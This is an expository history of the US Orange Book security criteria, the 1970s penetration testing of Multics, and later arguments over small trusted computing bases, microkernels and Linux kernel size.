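# The Orange Book and the retreat from formally assured operating systems

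## One computer, several levels of secrecy

The Orange Book, or Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, was the US Department of Defense's standard for grading the security of computer systems, first published in August 1983 and nicknamed for the colour of its cover. It grew out of some fifteen years of work by the Air Force and other defense agencies, which began with the fairly narrow military problem of how to let people with different security clearances use one computer. The agencies wanted operating systems whose security an outsider could check by argument, and at the highest grade by mathematical proof. Few products earned the higher grades. By the end of the 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, had replaced the book, and most of the computer industry had settled into shipping software and repairing its flaws as people found them.

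### Operating systems and time-sharing

An operating system is the program that shares out a computer's processor and memory among other programs and reads and writes files for them. Its core, the kernel, runs with full control of the hardware. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode and have to send the kernel a request for anything outside their own area, such as a file on disk. Anyone who gains control of the kernel therefore has access to everything on the machine.

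Early computers ran jobs in batches. Users handed in punched cards or paper tape, the machine ran one program after another, and users came back later for the printout. This was slow but easy to guard, because a military installation could lock the room, run a secret job, and take the tapes away before starting the next one. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, changed that. The operating system switched between users' programs so quickly that everyone at a terminal seemed to have the computer to themselves. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the start of a distinct concern with computer security to this change. Several users' programs and data now sat in main memory at the same time, and users worked at terminals out of sight of each other and of the machine's operators, so software had to provide the protection that a locked room had provided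 before.

### The Air Force Data Services Center

The Air Force Data Services Center was a computer bureau in the Pentagon whose work ranged from payroll to large military simulations. The US government sorts classified information into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and grants people clearances at the same levels. Anderson's 1972 report to the Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, described how the Center kept the levels apart. One IBM 7094 ran only Top Secret work. Two Honeywell 635s handled everything from unclassified to Secret, and all their users needed a Secret clearance, even for unclassified jobs. For people without clearances, the Center bought time on commercial machines, and it expected the cost to rise from $20,000 in 1970 to $500,000 in 1975. Each remote site for cleared users needed a $50,000 vault with encryption equipment, and the Center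 had nine such sites.

The Center wanted a single time-sharing system on which programmers with Secret clearances would write models and defense analysts would run them on Top Secret data, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner worked on the problem at the time for MITRE, a non-profit research contractor to the Air Force. Multilevel security means holding data of several classification levels on one computer whose users are not all cleared for all of it.

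The Center's plan was awkward because the less trusted people were writing the programs that the more trusted people would run. A spy among the programmers would not need to break into anything. The spy could write a model that did its job properly but also copied whatever it read into a file that the spy could open later. When an analyst ran the program, it would have the analyst's rights, so the copying would succeed. A program like this, with a useful function on the surface and a hidden one that abuses the rights of whoever runs it, is called a Trojan horse. Anderson credited the idea to Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency (NSA), and said a text editor was the ideal place to hide one, since an editor has to open its users' files anyway.

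Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Most commercial systems worked this way, but it does little against a Trojan horse, because a program the owner runs can share any file the owner could share. Under mandatory access control, the system compares the label on the data with the user's clearance, and users cannot override the result. The system would stop an analyst from passing Top Secret data to a Secret-cleared programmer, whether the analyst tried by mistake or through a rigged program. The Department of Defense (1985), in the second edition of the Orange Book, asked for both kinds of control at the higher grades, because military rules also restrict information to people who need it for their work, whatever their clearance.

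Labels are only as reliable as the operating system that applies them. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone get past a system's protections. A trap door is a hidden way past them that someone has planted. A tiger team attacks a system with its owner's consent to see whether it can get in. A patch repairs a particular flaw in software already in use.

Anderson included a worked attack on a Honeywell 635, the model that the Data Services Center used. The operators of the target machine knew that unrestricted programming was dangerous, so they had left terminal users only BASIC and a cut-down FORTRAN, without file access or subroutines. The attacker stored machine instructions as ordinary numbers in a FORTRAN array. FORTRAN has a statement that jumps to the place in the program that a variable indicates, and the compiler did not check that the variable held a valid destination. The attacker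 set the variable so that the machine jumped into the array and ran the instructions there. This code could call the file system directly, and it looked up users who did not exist. For each name, the operating system read part of its master list into memory supplied by the caller, found no match, and returned an error without wiping the memory. The attacker then read other people's names and passwords from that memory, and the attack left no trace.

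### The Ware and Anderson reports

The Department of Defense had begun asking for advice in 1967. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, one prompt was a contractor's proposal to sell commercial customers time on a mainframe that it also used for a classified aircraft project. The department found that it had no policy for such a case. The Defense Science Board, which advises the department, set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report.

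Ware's group distinguished a closed environment, in which cleared users work at guarded terminals over protected lines, from an open one that also admits uncleared users on ordinary lines. The group concluded that existing technology could make a closed system acceptably secure but not an open one. It advised against putting classified data on an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. One reason was that operating systems had grown so large that it was "impossible to exhaustively test for every conceivable set of conditions". The group also urged the department to name a body to certify systems, and to influence manufacturers early enough that they would build security in from the start. The report was classified, although its contents were available in any good technical library, and RAND reissued it for the public only in 1979.

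This left the Air Force with no way to meet its requirement. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science from MIT, felt that Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions, and in 1972 he commissioned a second panel. James Anderson, an independent consultant, wrote its report, and Lipner was a member.

The panel was mainly concerned with the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who sets out to subvert the machine by programming it. Clearing every user to the highest level on the machine removes this threat by definition, which is why most military systems ran that way. A multilevel system brings it back. Ware's group might well have counted the Data Services Center's plan as a closed environment, since its users would all have held some clearance and worked at guarded terminals. Anderson (1972), however, held in *Computer Security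 Technology Planning Study* that nobody could yet certify any multilevel system on which users wrote general programs, and complained that Ware's criteria were necessary but not sufficient.

The panel had little faith in repairs. It knew of no tiger team that had failed to break into a system, and a failure would not have proved a system secure, because the team might have missed flaws. It cited one large system whose owners spent 10 to 15 person-years making over 250 changes after a successful attack. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work. The panel estimated that breaking into an untouched commercial system would cost under $3,000, and breaking into a patched one about $8,000.

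It proposed designing security in from the beginning, around what it called a reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every access to data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough to analyse completely. The part of the software that does this is the security kernel. Existing products, such as the Honeywell 635, fell far short of this. The 635's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when it was acting for a user. The operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

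To justify the expense, Anderson estimated that the lack of secure multilevel systems was costing the Air Force about $100 million a year. The panel started with the $342 million spent annually on data-processing staff and equipment and added $5 million for physical security. It then judged that working around insecure machines raised the cost of an average system by about 40 percent. The workarounds included buying duplicate computers, holding classified work until night, when terminals could be shut off, and getting high clearances for people who didn't otherwise need them. If the $347 million total already includes the 40 percent increase, the increase comes to $99 million. (The panel's footnote loosely describes it as 40 percent of the total, which would be $139 million.) The estimate therefore rests almost entirely on the panel's judgement of an average, and the panel thought the increase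 for individual systems ranged from 10 percent to over 100 percent. The estimate also leaves out whatever an enemy might gain by breaking in. Still, the panel was asking for only $8 million to develop a prototype and some $21 million for related work, which a much smaller saving would have covered.

### From building systems to grading them

Anderson's panel assumed that the government would pay for the research, write specifications, and buy systems from whoever could meet them. Lipner, looking back forty years later, finds the panel's report "surprisingly silent" about a commercial computer industry that designed products for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many.

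Schell arranged an Air Force project to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had developed and Honeywell sold, around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully funded the project, and it had ended by 1976. The Data Services Center got something more modest, an ordinary Multics with labels and mandatory controls added, which let Secret-cleared users work on the same system as Top Secret data. Air Force testers had broken into Multics as well. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then paid for at least four more secure operating systems, nearly all developed by government contractors that had no commercial product in which to use the results.

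In the late 1970s Steve Walker, who had run ARPA's security research before moving to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, reversed the policy. The government would write criteria, manufacturers would build products for the general market, and government evaluators would grade them. Why Walker did so is unclear. Lipner reports that Walker did not explain the change in his oral history, and that a colleague traced it to a 1977 workshop whose published proceedings contain no explicit call for such a plan. Manufacturers disliked the new plan less than building to government specifications. But under it, the military would get strong systems only if companies thought them worth making.

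In January 1981 the department opened a Computer Security Center within the NSA, with Schell as deputy director. Sheila Brand of the Center was the main author of the 1983 Orange Book. In December 1985 the department reissued the book as a formal standard, DoD 5200.28-STD, and required its own agencies to use it when evaluating the security of systems that handled classified or other sensitive data. A manufacturer who wanted a grade submitted a finished product with its design documents and source code. A team from the Center tested the product against the criteria and placed it in one of seven classes, and the result went on a public list. The agency that ran a graded machine still had to approve the whole installation before anyone could put secrets on it.

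| Class | Name | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Went through evaluation and met the requirements of no higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Keeps users' files apart, for people who cooperate and work at one level of secrecy |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Adds finer control and a log that ties actions to individual users |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Adds labels on data and mandatory access control |
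| B2 | Structured protection | Extends mandatory control to the whole system, bases it on a mathematical model, and deals with covert channels (leaks through shared resources that the model does not treat as data) |
| B3 | Security domains | Has a core that meets all the requirements of a reference monitor |
| A1 | Verified design | Has the same features as B3, with a formal analysis of the design |

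The Orange Book addresses the multilevel problem only from B1 upward. A 1979 MITRE draft had required extensive mandatory controls at every level above the lowest evaluated one. The Center added the C classes because most commercial products had no such controls, and it expected companies to enter at C2 and work their way up. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". A 1982 draft used the Data Services Center's version of Multics as the example for B2.

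A1, the top of the scale, required the same features as B3, but the Department of Defense asked for better evidence that they worked.

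## Assurance, and what the Multics break-ins showed

Assurance means the grounds for believing that a system's security features work and that nobody can bypass them. A buyer can check the manual for features such as passwords, access lists and labels, but the manual is little help in judging whether a programmer with an ordinary account could get round them. The difference between classes B3 and A1 is assurance.

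Assurance also differs from reliability. A reliable system rarely fails in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the rare input that makes it fail and then uses that input every time. A flaw that honest users would trigger once in a thousand years hardly affects reliability, but it may expose every file on the machine.

A clean record doesn't provide much assurance either. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) compared the Air Force's trust in its computers with Germany's trust in the Enigma cipher machine during the Second World War. The Germans had no firm evidence that anyone was reading their messages, so they kept using Enigma while the British decoded them. Schell complained that people were already citing the lack of intelligence about computer break-ins as evidence of good security, when "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security".

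### The argument for proof

The case for seeking assurance through proof builds on what Anderson's panel had said about tiger teams and repairs, and runs roughly as follows:

1. An attack team can show that a system has flaws but not that none remain, and repairs can add new ones.
2. Someone may have planted a trap door that opens only for a secret key, and testing will not reveal it.
3. Confidence that a system will withstand a capable attacker therefore has to come from somewhere else, namely an analysis of the protection mechanism that covers every case.

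In *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective that reprints their 1974 evaluation of the Multics operating system, Karger and Schell held that when a team finds no flaws, this shows only that the team failed to find any. That is a little too strong, because a long search by skilled people is some evidence that a system is secure. But it is poor evidence that the system is secure against an opponent who can search for longer, and it is almost worthless for ruling out a trap door that opens only with a key. Karger and Schell used a 72-bit key, which has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 150 million years.

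The argument supports a complete analysis, which need not be a mathematical proof. People could read the code instead, if there were little enough of it and they made no mistakes. But even a proof about a design, or about the source code, doesn't cover later changes to the machine code. Karger and Schell planted their trap doors in the machine code, and in 1974 they foresaw that an attacker could also hide one in the compiler, the program that produces machine code.

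### Why Multics was a good test

Multics was about the best that careful engineering could produce without proof. MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began it in 1965 as a "computer utility", a large machine that would serve many customers with conflicting interests, and protecting those customers from each other was a goal from the start. Honeywell later took it over from General Electric. The designers were not mainly concerned with spies, and Van Vleck, who was one of them, notes in *B2 Security Evaluation* that a 1965 paper on the system's structure expressly disclaimed any protection against sustained and intelligent espionage.

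Multics divided memory into segments, such as a program or a file, and each segment had a list of its permitted users. The processor was supposed to check the user's rights on every access. Programs ran in one of eight rings of privilege, with the core of the operating system in ring 0. A program in an outer ring could enter an inner one only at fixed points.

The choice of programming language also helped protect Multics against buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. Attackers use this to make a program jump to their own instructions. The developers wrote most of Multics in PL/I, in which every piece of text has a maximum length and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. C, which most later systems used, leaves that check to the programmer. The Multics hardware also prevented data from being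 run as instructions and stopped any program that tried to access memory past the end of a segment. Ring 0 was also small. By Karger and Schell's rough estimate, it was a little over a third of the size of one module of SELinux, the NSA's strengthened version of Linux.

When the Air Force proposed a research project to strengthen Multics for the Data Services Center, Honeywell at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. The Air Force carried out the evaluation to change the company's mind.

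### The break-ins

Schell, who had written his doctoral thesis on Multics, did the work with Paul Karger, an Air Force lieutenant who had worked on the system as an MIT undergraduate. The work took less than half of one person's time. They planned to find one weakness in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures, without the staff noticing. They practised on an Air Force Multics system in Rome, New York, and then attacked the one at MIT.

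To test the hardware, they wrote a program that attempted a privileged or illegal operation about once a minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours over a year. No component failed, but the program found one unusual sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access check. Honeywell said that a modification to the MIT machine had introduced the error, and that its engineers had then made the same modification at every other site.

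One of the software flaws was in the routine that checked requests to ring 0. A user's program could give ring 0 an address at which to write a result, and the routine first checked that the user was allowed to write there. Karger and Schell supplied an address with a hardware option that made it point to another location each time the processor followed it. The routine followed it once and found a harmless location, but ring 0 then followed it again and wrote into protected memory. Finding and exploiting this flaw took about 30 hours of work.

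Another flaw shows what can go wrong when people rely on reading the code. Multics had originally locked one of the processor's registers (small stores inside the processor), and code in ring 0 relied on the lock. The designers later removed the lock because it got in the way of some programming languages. They began searching ring 0 for code that still depended on it, but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that the search had missed something, and found a privileged routine that still trusted the register. Through it they could read or change any word in memory. When they first tried a related flaw in the same routine, the system crashed, and the maintenance staff attributed the crash to a disk error.

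The Air Force team could now change the protected record of their identity, which gave them the rights of any user, including the administrators, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They also copied the password file, which held the passwords only in scrambled form, and worked out how to reverse the scrambling. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck recalls a meeting at Honeywell where the team handed over Van Vleck's password on a slip of paper.

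Librarians at MIT regularly checked the dates on system files for signs of tampering. Multics had a routine for restoring the original dates when someone reloaded a file from a backup tape, and any user could call it. Karger and Schell altered a system file and then used the routine to put the old date back.

The attacks took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Karger and Schell thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done the same. Some people later said the pair had succeeded only because they had special access. Karger and Schell replied that they had left the Multics team months before anyone thought of the evaluation, that they used no privileged accounts at MIT, and that any user there could read the system's source code. Their experience must have helped, although a foreign intelligence service could presumably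 have hired someone with as much.

Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, checked the rings in hardware, which closed the holes the team had used. In September 1973 the team broke into a 6180 at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix and printed a message on the operator's console. The message quoted a Honeywell press release that had wrongly announced that the Air Force now certified Multics as secure. The attack took less than five hours to develop, but Honeywell did not find the cause until March 1974. Schell traced the flaw to the changes that had fixed the earlier flaws.

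### The trap door that Honeywell shipped

Karger and Schell planted a trap door with a 72-bit key in a ring 0 routine at MIT. A caller who supplied the key could read or change any word that ring 0 could reach, while the routine worked normally for everyone else. They told Honeywell about it in the spring of 1973, and Honeywell recompiled the routine so that the trap door would not spread to other sites.

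They put the other trap door into the MIT system on which the developers were preparing the software for the 6180. It was deliberately harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell sent it out with the product, and Karger and Schell confirmed that it had reached the Data Services Center's machine in the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at it briefly, but nobody found it until about a year later, when General Motors was auditing its own Multics and the altered routine returned an odd error. Harry Quackenboss, who was working at the General Motors site, gives a different account on the Multicians website, in which the Multics developers telephoned, asked Quackenboss to try a particular command, and then explained the change.

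Schell's 1979 article seems to merge the two trap doors. It describes a single trap door of fewer than ten instructions in a system of 100,000, which needed a password and went out to every site, and which the manufacturer could not find even when it knew how the trap door worked. By Karger and Schell's fuller accounts, the one with the password never left MIT, and the one that shipped was harmless and was eventually found. There is therefore strong evidence that an outsider could get a change into the manufacturer's product, but weaker evidence that a trap door would stay hidden for years, since that claim rests more on the odds against hitting on the password than on the experiment.

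### The verdict and the B2 rating

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could not withstand a deliberate attack, and that no fix or restriction would improve it significantly. They still thought it much better than its rivals. They judged that people with Secret and Top Secret clearances could share it at the Data Services Center if labels were added and the code was thoroughly reviewed. This depended on the Air Force deciding that nobody with a Secret clearance would attack the machine. An open system, with uncleared users, would need an operating system rebuilt around a security kernel.

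Honeywell shipped the labels and mandatory controls to every Multics customer, so Multics programmers had to make their programs work with the controls. On most other systems such controls were optional, and many programmers didn't know they existed. The Center eventually ran six Multics machines, two of which held data at more than one security level.

The government began formally evaluating Multics in December 1982. Olin Sibert, a consultant on the evaluation team, expected it to find no serious flaws, but he wrote a working attack on the evening after the first day's discussion. Van Vleck reports that the team confirmed 70 flaws, about three quarters of which were no use to an attacker. Five would have let any logged-in user take over the system. None was a design error, and Honeywell corrected everything that mattered before Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985. But these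 flaws had remained through a decade of work by people who knew about the earlier break-ins. Marvin Schaefer, one of the senior staff who ran the evaluations, recalled that they had expected more than one attack to succeed against a B2 Multics. Honeywell cancelled Multics in June 1986, and the last site shut down in 2000.

### The kernel that nobody finished

Honeywell, MIT and MITRE had meanwhile worked on Schell's project to build the kernel. In *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project*, Schroeder, Clark and colleagues (1977) explained why nobody could certify the existing system. An auditor would have had to understand some 54,000 lines of code that perhaps a hundred programmers had worked on, without a simple statement of what counted as secure. The plan was to simplify the code, write a formal specification of the new kernel, and prove that the specification obeyed a mathematical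 model of military security.

They did not expect to prove that all of the code matched the specification, because the methods of the time could not handle a program that large. They proposed to prove what they could, have small expert teams read every line, put the system into use and trace its failures, and have a tiger team try to break into it. They thought none of these would be enough alone.

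In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the Air Force's computer security work, and the kernel project stopped that autumn. The researchers had tried ways to simplify the system and written most of the specifications, but they had not verified them or built the new kernel. Multics was therefore never formally verified and never became an A1 system.

### The 2002 retrospective

By 2002 governments and companies were connecting systems that Karger and Schell considered weaker than Multics to the internet, a far more hostile setting than the one for which they had approved Multics. Karger and Schell saw only four possible explanations: the newer systems might be much more secure than Karger and Schell believed; attackers might be less capable or less motivated than in the 1970s; the information might be less valuable; or people might be unwilling or unable to see that they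 needed much better technical solutions. They clearly favoured the last.

One objection to comparing Multics with later systems is that few people attacked Multics, while many people attack the others. Part of the evidence for Multics was that its published record of flaws contained essentially no buffer overflows. But Multics ran in locked rooms under trusted operators, and the 1980s evaluation left out its network software, so a short list of known flaws is close to the kind of evidence that Schell had rejected in 1979. One of the five serious flaws from the 1984 tests was also closely related to a buffer overflow. A routine used a number from the caller as a position in a table without checking that it was small enough, so it could write beyond the table's end. The advantages of PL/I and the Multics hardware don't depend on how many people attacked the system, so the comparison still has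 some value, but it can't show how much safer Multics would have been on the internet.

Their list also leaves out cost. In *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, Shapiro (2004) argues that Multics failed because it was expensive, tied to unusual hardware and designed for central computing at a time when cheap computers were spreading to individual departments. Early microprocessors could not support even basic protection. By the time later ones could, Shapiro writes, users were committed to a large body of insecure software that would be hard to replace.

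## The trusted computing base: small kernels against feature-rich operating systems

Anderson's panel required a reference monitor to check every access to data, to resist tampering and to be small enough to analyse completely. UNIX, whose design Linux follows, meets none of these conditions. Jaeger (2008) points out in *Security in Ordinary Operating Systems* that the UNIX kernel checks permissions on files but not on network connections. Programs running as root, the administrator's account, can load new code into the kernel or write to its memory. So much code runs as root that nobody could analyse it all.

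The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that has to work correctly for the security policy to hold. It includes the security kernel, the hardware beneath it, and any other program that could break the policy. On UNIX, Jaeger includes every program that runs as root. A component is called "trusted" because security depends on it, whether or not there are good grounds for relying on it.

### Why the TCB is larger than the kernel

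Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained the difference with a print spooler, the program that queues users' documents for the printer. A multilevel kernel stops a program from reading data above its own security level or writing to files below it, where a Trojan horse could pass secrets down.

The print spooler has to read everyone's documents, so it runs at the highest level, say Top Secret. If its queue files are also Top Secret, a user with a Secret clearance can't check the status of a print job, so designers usually gave each queue file the level of its owner. But then the spooler can't delete a Secret file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing to a lower level, and old files pile up. The usual solution was to make the spooler a trusted process, which the kernel exempts from the rule against writing to a lower level. A flaw or trap door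 in the spooler could then copy Top Secret text into a Secret file without the kernel stopping it, so an examiner has to check the spooler too.

Real systems had many programs that were exempt from the kernel's rules. In KSOS, Ford Aerospace's attempt to run UNIX programs on a security kernel, these included printing, backup and some network software. The ACCAT Guard, a Navy system built on KSOS, passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one, and a security officer had to approve each downward message. The kernel let information flow only upward, so trusted processes had to carry every downward message past it. Verifying those processes took far more effort than planned, and Rushby could not see what the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security. *Trusted software verification*, a case study of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating,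 notes that most earlier verification work had dealt only with kernels.

Rushby proposed treating a secure system as several machines, each with one job, joined by a few wires. A print server would have rules suited to printing. If everything had to fit on one computer, a "separation kernel" would keep the parts apart and provide only the permitted connections.

One of Rushby's examples was a device that encrypts messages on their way to a network. One program handles the readable messages, another handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. Some information, such as packet headers, has to bypass the encryption unit, so a small program called a censor checks that it looks legitimate. The censor is the only software in the device that has to be trusted, because the two larger programs have no other way to communicate. A rigged program could still hide a little data in the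 headers. Rushby granted that the parts of such a system interact and are hard to specify, but argued that a conventional kernel has the same interactions in a less visible form.

### What the size figures count

Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, warned against careless comparisons of kernel sizes. A UCLA team had kept its kernel small partly by leaving security-relevant functions outside it. Size also depends on how the security policy is defined. Schroeder and colleagues counted every Multics program that affected any kind of access control, while MITRE, for its own kernel, counted only what enforced mandatory access control.

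The SCOMP figures below come from Jaeger, and those for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX security kernel come from *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues. The figures for LOCK, which Honeywell and its spin-off Secure Computing developed for the government, come from Smith's *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (2001). The Linux figures come from *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, for which sk ran four counting programs on a test release from June 2026.

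| System | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's demonstration kernel, mid-1970s | about 1,000 instructions | The kernel of a prototype that did very little |
| Multics, 1974 | 54,000 lines | The central supervisor, all of which could compromise security |
| SCOMP | 10,000 lines, plus 11,000 | The kernel, plus 23 trusted processes; file-system functions that also needed trust are extra |
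| VAX security kernel | 48,785 statements | Executable statements only, including the trusted processes, which ran inside the kernel |
| LOCK | 115,887 lines | The software of the whole TCB, of which under 1,000 lines ran in kernel mode |
| Linux 7.2-rc1 | about 32.4 million lines | The whole source tree without comments and blank lines |

LOCK had a larger TCB than the VAX kernel but less code in kernel mode, because it ran almost all of its TCB, including the device drivers, as ordinary processes. Digital ran its whole TCB in kernel mode, with no hardware barriers between the layers. That included the printing software, which labelled each page and separated one user's printout from the next, so Digital's TCB figure includes the kind of program that Rushby had worried about.

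Linux has 43.2 million lines if every line in every file is counted, and 32.4 million lines of code. The second figure includes documentation and descriptions of hardware, and C source and header files make up about 28 million lines of it. More than half of Linux consists of drivers, according to Leemhuis in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and the driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines. The whole of Linux is some 280 times the size of LOCK's TCB, but the gap on a particular machine is much smaller because no computer needs more than a small part of this code.

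### The case for a small TCB

The argument for a small trusted computing base has three premises: the number of flaws grows with the amount of code, a flaw in privileged code can compromise the whole system, and people can fully check only small programs.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, support the premise about flaws with published estimates of 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines. At the lowest rate, the 26 million lines of Linux at the time would contain 13,000 bugs. They also estimate 30,000 for the Windows kernel, but they took its size from a Quora answer about Windows 10, and that figure probably includes far more than the kernel. Most of the Linux code never runs on a given machine, and most bugs are no use to an attacker, but if a machine ran only a tenth of Linux and only one bug in a hundred were useful, 13 would remain. Small size isn't enough by itself. At the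 same rate, LOCK's TCB would contain about 58 bugs, and seL4, a kernel of some 9,000 lines whose code its developers have verified, would have had four or five without the proof.

How much code runs with full privileges depends on how designers divide up the system. Linux is monolithic, so its file systems, network software and drivers all run inside the kernel, where any of them can bypass every protection. A microkernel keeps only basic functions in kernel mode, such as managing memory and passing messages, and runs the rest as separate processes called servers. Biggs and colleagues describe a Linux driver for wireless devices that miscalculated a length, which let an attacker's data packet overwrite kernel memory. On a microkernel, the same driver would control little more than its own connection.

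But moving a function out of the kernel does not always end the need to trust it. An application still depends on the file system to return the right data, wherever the file system runs. To measure how much this matters, Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux flaws that the public vulnerability database rated critical as of late 2017. They judged how each flaw would affect a security-critical application on a hypothetical system with all of Linux's functions but built on seL4. The application needed the network, file storage and the display. Two of the researchers rated each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They left three flaws unrated because there was too little information.

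| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the design alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only deny the application a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

"The Jury Is In: Monolithic OS Design Is Flawed" concludes that 96 percent of the critical Linux flaws it examined would no longer be critical in a system built on a microkernel. This is accurate by the paper's definition, since an attacker would no longer control the whole machine. But the largest group, 43 flaws, would still expose the application's data. These are instances of the spooler problem, in which a program outside the kernel must still be trusted with the data it handles. The 12 flaws that only verification would remove were in functions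 that any kernel has to perform, such as managing memory.

The study has other weaknesses. The comparison system does not exist, and Heiser helped to create seL4. The study assumes an application that encrypts its network traffic and files so that it need not rely on the servers, which by the study's own account most existing applications do not do. The ratings also involve judgement. The text classes one file-system flaw as only a denial of service, but the table of results lists it as exposing and altering data. And 74 of the 115 flaws have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, so the sample mostly reflects two years of reporting. The evidence that separation limits damage is fairly strong, because the mechanism is clear in many cases, but the exact percentages deserve less weight.

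*microkerneldude's microkernels really do improve security (2018)*, a post on Heiser's blog, puts the original verification of seL4 at about 12 person-years and states that the effort grows with the square of the code's size. If that rule held at any scale, verifying the Linux of 2018 would have taken about 100 million person-years, and verifying one percent of it about 10,000. Nobody has tested the rule over such a range, so these figures are rough. But the same rule gives about 2,000 person-years for LOCK's TCB, which suggests that even the A1 systems were too large for a complete proof of their code by seL4's methods.

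### The cost of crossing boundaries

Protected parts have to request services from each other, and each request takes time. On a monolithic system, a program gets a service by entering the kernel and returning, which takes two changes of processor mode. On a microkernel, the program sends a message to a server and gets a reply, which Biggs and colleagues count as four mode changes and two switches between processes.

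The early security kernels were slow. Landwehr reported that KSOS had aimed for about half the speed of ordinary UNIX and fallen far short. KVM/370, a version of IBM's virtual machine system rebuilt around a security kernel, reached between 10 and 50 percent of the original's speed, depending on the workload. The VAX kernel managed 30 to 90 percent of the speed of VMS, Digital's ordinary operating system. Karger and colleagues cautioned that nobody had tuned KVM/370 and that the two tests used different baselines. They thought KVM/370 lost time because many requests went through an intermediate program before reaching the kernel. Digital let virtual machines call the kernel directly, which was faster but made the kernel bigger.

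LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of its hardware supplier's own UNIX on a commercial benchmark, but a separate processor made its access decisions while the main one kept working.

A similar dispute arose over microkernels, which were popular research projects in the 1980s. IBM spent about $2 billion on Workplace OS, a microkernel-based product that failed, and in 1993 two researchers argued that microkernels were inherently slow. That year Jochen Liedtke presented L4, a microkernel designed around fast messages. Biggs and colleagues, who favour microkernels, say L4 settled the dispute, because sending a message to an L4 server and getting a reply takes 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond.

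The best-known test came in 1997, when Hermann Härtig's group in Dresden and Liedtke ran Linux as an ordinary process on L4. On a benchmark that simulated many users, its maximum throughput was only 5 percent lower than native Linux's. The loss for Linux on Mach, an older microkernel, was about five times as large when Linux ran inside the kernel and seven times as large when it ran outside. The simplest system call still took more than twice as long on L4 as on native Linux, but programs spend little time on such calls.

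The 1997 test is good evidence that a fast microkernel need not slow a system much, but the test ran Linux as a single process. An attacker who took over that process could still reach the data of every program that used it. The security gains that Biggs and colleagues describe require splitting Linux's functions among many servers. A single request may then cross several boundaries, and the 1997 test did not measure how much that would slow the system.

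### Features, compatibility and Windows NT

Buyers cared about application software as well as speed. Honeywell had planned to run UNIX programs on SCOMP through an emulator on top of the kernel, but found this too slow and too insecure. SCOMP therefore had its own interface, and every application had to be written for it. Honeywell wrote a word processor, a spreadsheet, a database and an email program. Jaeger reports that other vendors' office software for ordinary systems had more features, and that government employees adopted it along with the insecure systems it ran on.

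Digital took compatibility more seriously. An emulator for VMS would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update it with every change to VMS. Its engineers instead had the kernel imitate the VAX hardware, which changed much less often, so that VMS and Digital's version of UNIX could run on top with few modifications. About 40 engineers and managers used the kernel each day to do their work on it. But the engineers left out some features to keep the TCB simple. Each virtual machine got a fixed share of memory, which limited how many could run at once. The version that Karger and colleagues described also had no high-speed network connections, and Digital never sold the kernel.

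Microsoft enlarged the kernel in Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, by moving into it most of the window and graphics code, which earlier versions had kept in a separate process. It did this to improve speed and save memory, since programs no longer had to switch to another process and back each time they drew on the screen. It also argued that stability would hardly suffer, because NT could not run without the graphics process and a crash there had already stopped the whole machine.

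The argument about stability was reasonable, and the old process had such extensive rights that it was already part of the TCB. But the change weakened security, because an attacker who exploited a flaw in the graphics code could now run instructions directly in the kernel. In 2011 investigators found that the spying program Duqu had used a Word document with a rigged font to exploit a flaw in the kernel's font-handling code. Microsoft later moved font handling into a restricted process in Windows 10.

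### Small trusted parts in current systems

The idea of a small trusted core survives mainly underneath or beside large operating systems. A hypervisor, the modern descendant of Digital's design, runs several operating systems in separate virtual machines, and cloud providers use hypervisors to keep customers apart. Xen, a widely used hypervisor, has a few hundred thousand lines of code. But a typical installation gives one virtual machine, running ordinary Linux, control over the others and the hardware, so that Linux system is also part of the TCB. KVM, another common hypervisor, is part of Linux itself.

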